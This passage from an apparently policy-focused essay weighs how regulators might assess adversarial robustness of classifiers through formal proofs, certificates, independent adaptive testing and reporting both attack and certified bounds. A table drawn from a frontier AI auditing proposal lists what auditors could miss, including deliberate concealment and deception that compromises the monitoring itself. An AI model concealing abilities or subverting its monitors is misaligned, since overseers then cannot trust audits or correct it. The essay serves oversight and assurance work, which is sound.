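A regulator could require a proof wherever engineers can write down all the relevant inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are good candidates because each has only five inputs. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attack results where both are available, but point out that robustness proofs, unlike proofs in cryptography, usually cover only a list of specific examples. For ACAS Xu, a regulator could instead ask for a proof over whole ranges of speeds and distances. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) shows how to turn written requirements for robot software into formal statements and link the verification results to claims in an assurance case.

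Cullen and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that certificates can replace security work instead of supporting it. They suggest that smaller organisations may be able to satisfy auditors simply by recording certificates. A supplier could then certify whatever is easiest to prove and neglect the rest.

A regulator can limit this by basing the property on the system's hazards rather than on what the supplier can easily prove, and by accepting the certificate as support for one claim among several. *When to Trust AI* (2023) assumes that safety assurance also needs regulated processes and clear accountability. This approach works for a few sensor readings but is less convincing for photographs.

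### Relying on independent adaptive testing

Another policy would rely on outside experts who design attacks for each system. The most detailed recent proposal for outside assessment is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns companies that build the most capable AI models. It defines four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that it calls very uncertain.

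| Level | Duration | Access to the system | Rough cost | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and scores through an interface | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to find; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals, logs and training data | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
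| 3, high | Several years | All models, with full access to internals | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Level 3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Only the first level was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January. For an image classifier, that level of access would allow Square Attack but not PGD. A supplier can hand over a small classifier's weights much more easily than a leading AI company can share its main model, so a regulator could reasonably demand more access for less money.

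Several of the other recommendations also apply to classifiers. Auditors should choose their own measures, disclose their financial ties and, from level 2, check that the model they examined is the one in use. Their findings should lapse when a key assumption no longer holds. For an attack result, a newly published stronger attack would be a sensible reason to retest.

Even when an independent tester's attack fails, a stronger attack may succeed. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 had passed peer review. If a regulator fixes the test procedure to make results comparable, testers are less able to adapt their attacks to each defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their own checklist for evaluating defences are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy all of them.

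The regulator can at least measure how good the tester is. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying new attacks on defences already known to be broken, or on models with a deliberate flaw. A tester who misses a planted flaw gives the regulator little reason to trust a clean result on the real system. Testers can also attack the camera, the image-loading code and kinds of change that no verifier covers, and the regulator can rerun any successful attack.

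### Requiring both bounds

A regulator could instead require a supplier to report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same network, images and threat model. The regulator would then see that only 328 images are unresolved for B. It would also see that the lower bound on A's robust accuracy is about zero, so the case for A's robustness depends on the quality of the attack.

Regulators risk rewarding a narrow gap between attack results and certified guarantees. Suppliers would then have a reason to choose networks like B, which makes 1,036 more mistakes than A on 10,000 unaltered images. Even the program that answers "frog" to every image has no gap. For many large networks, the certified figure would be close to zero, so requiring it would add paperwork but little information.

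A regulator can avoid these incentives by requiring suppliers to report both bounds and clean accuracy without setting a maximum gap, and by accepting a lower bound of zero. Having both bounds can also reveal errors. If separate teams produce them with separate code, and an attack succeeds on an image that the verifier certified, at least one team has made a mistake. This check is quick for a network of B's size, because the verifier can process 1,000 images in less than a working day.
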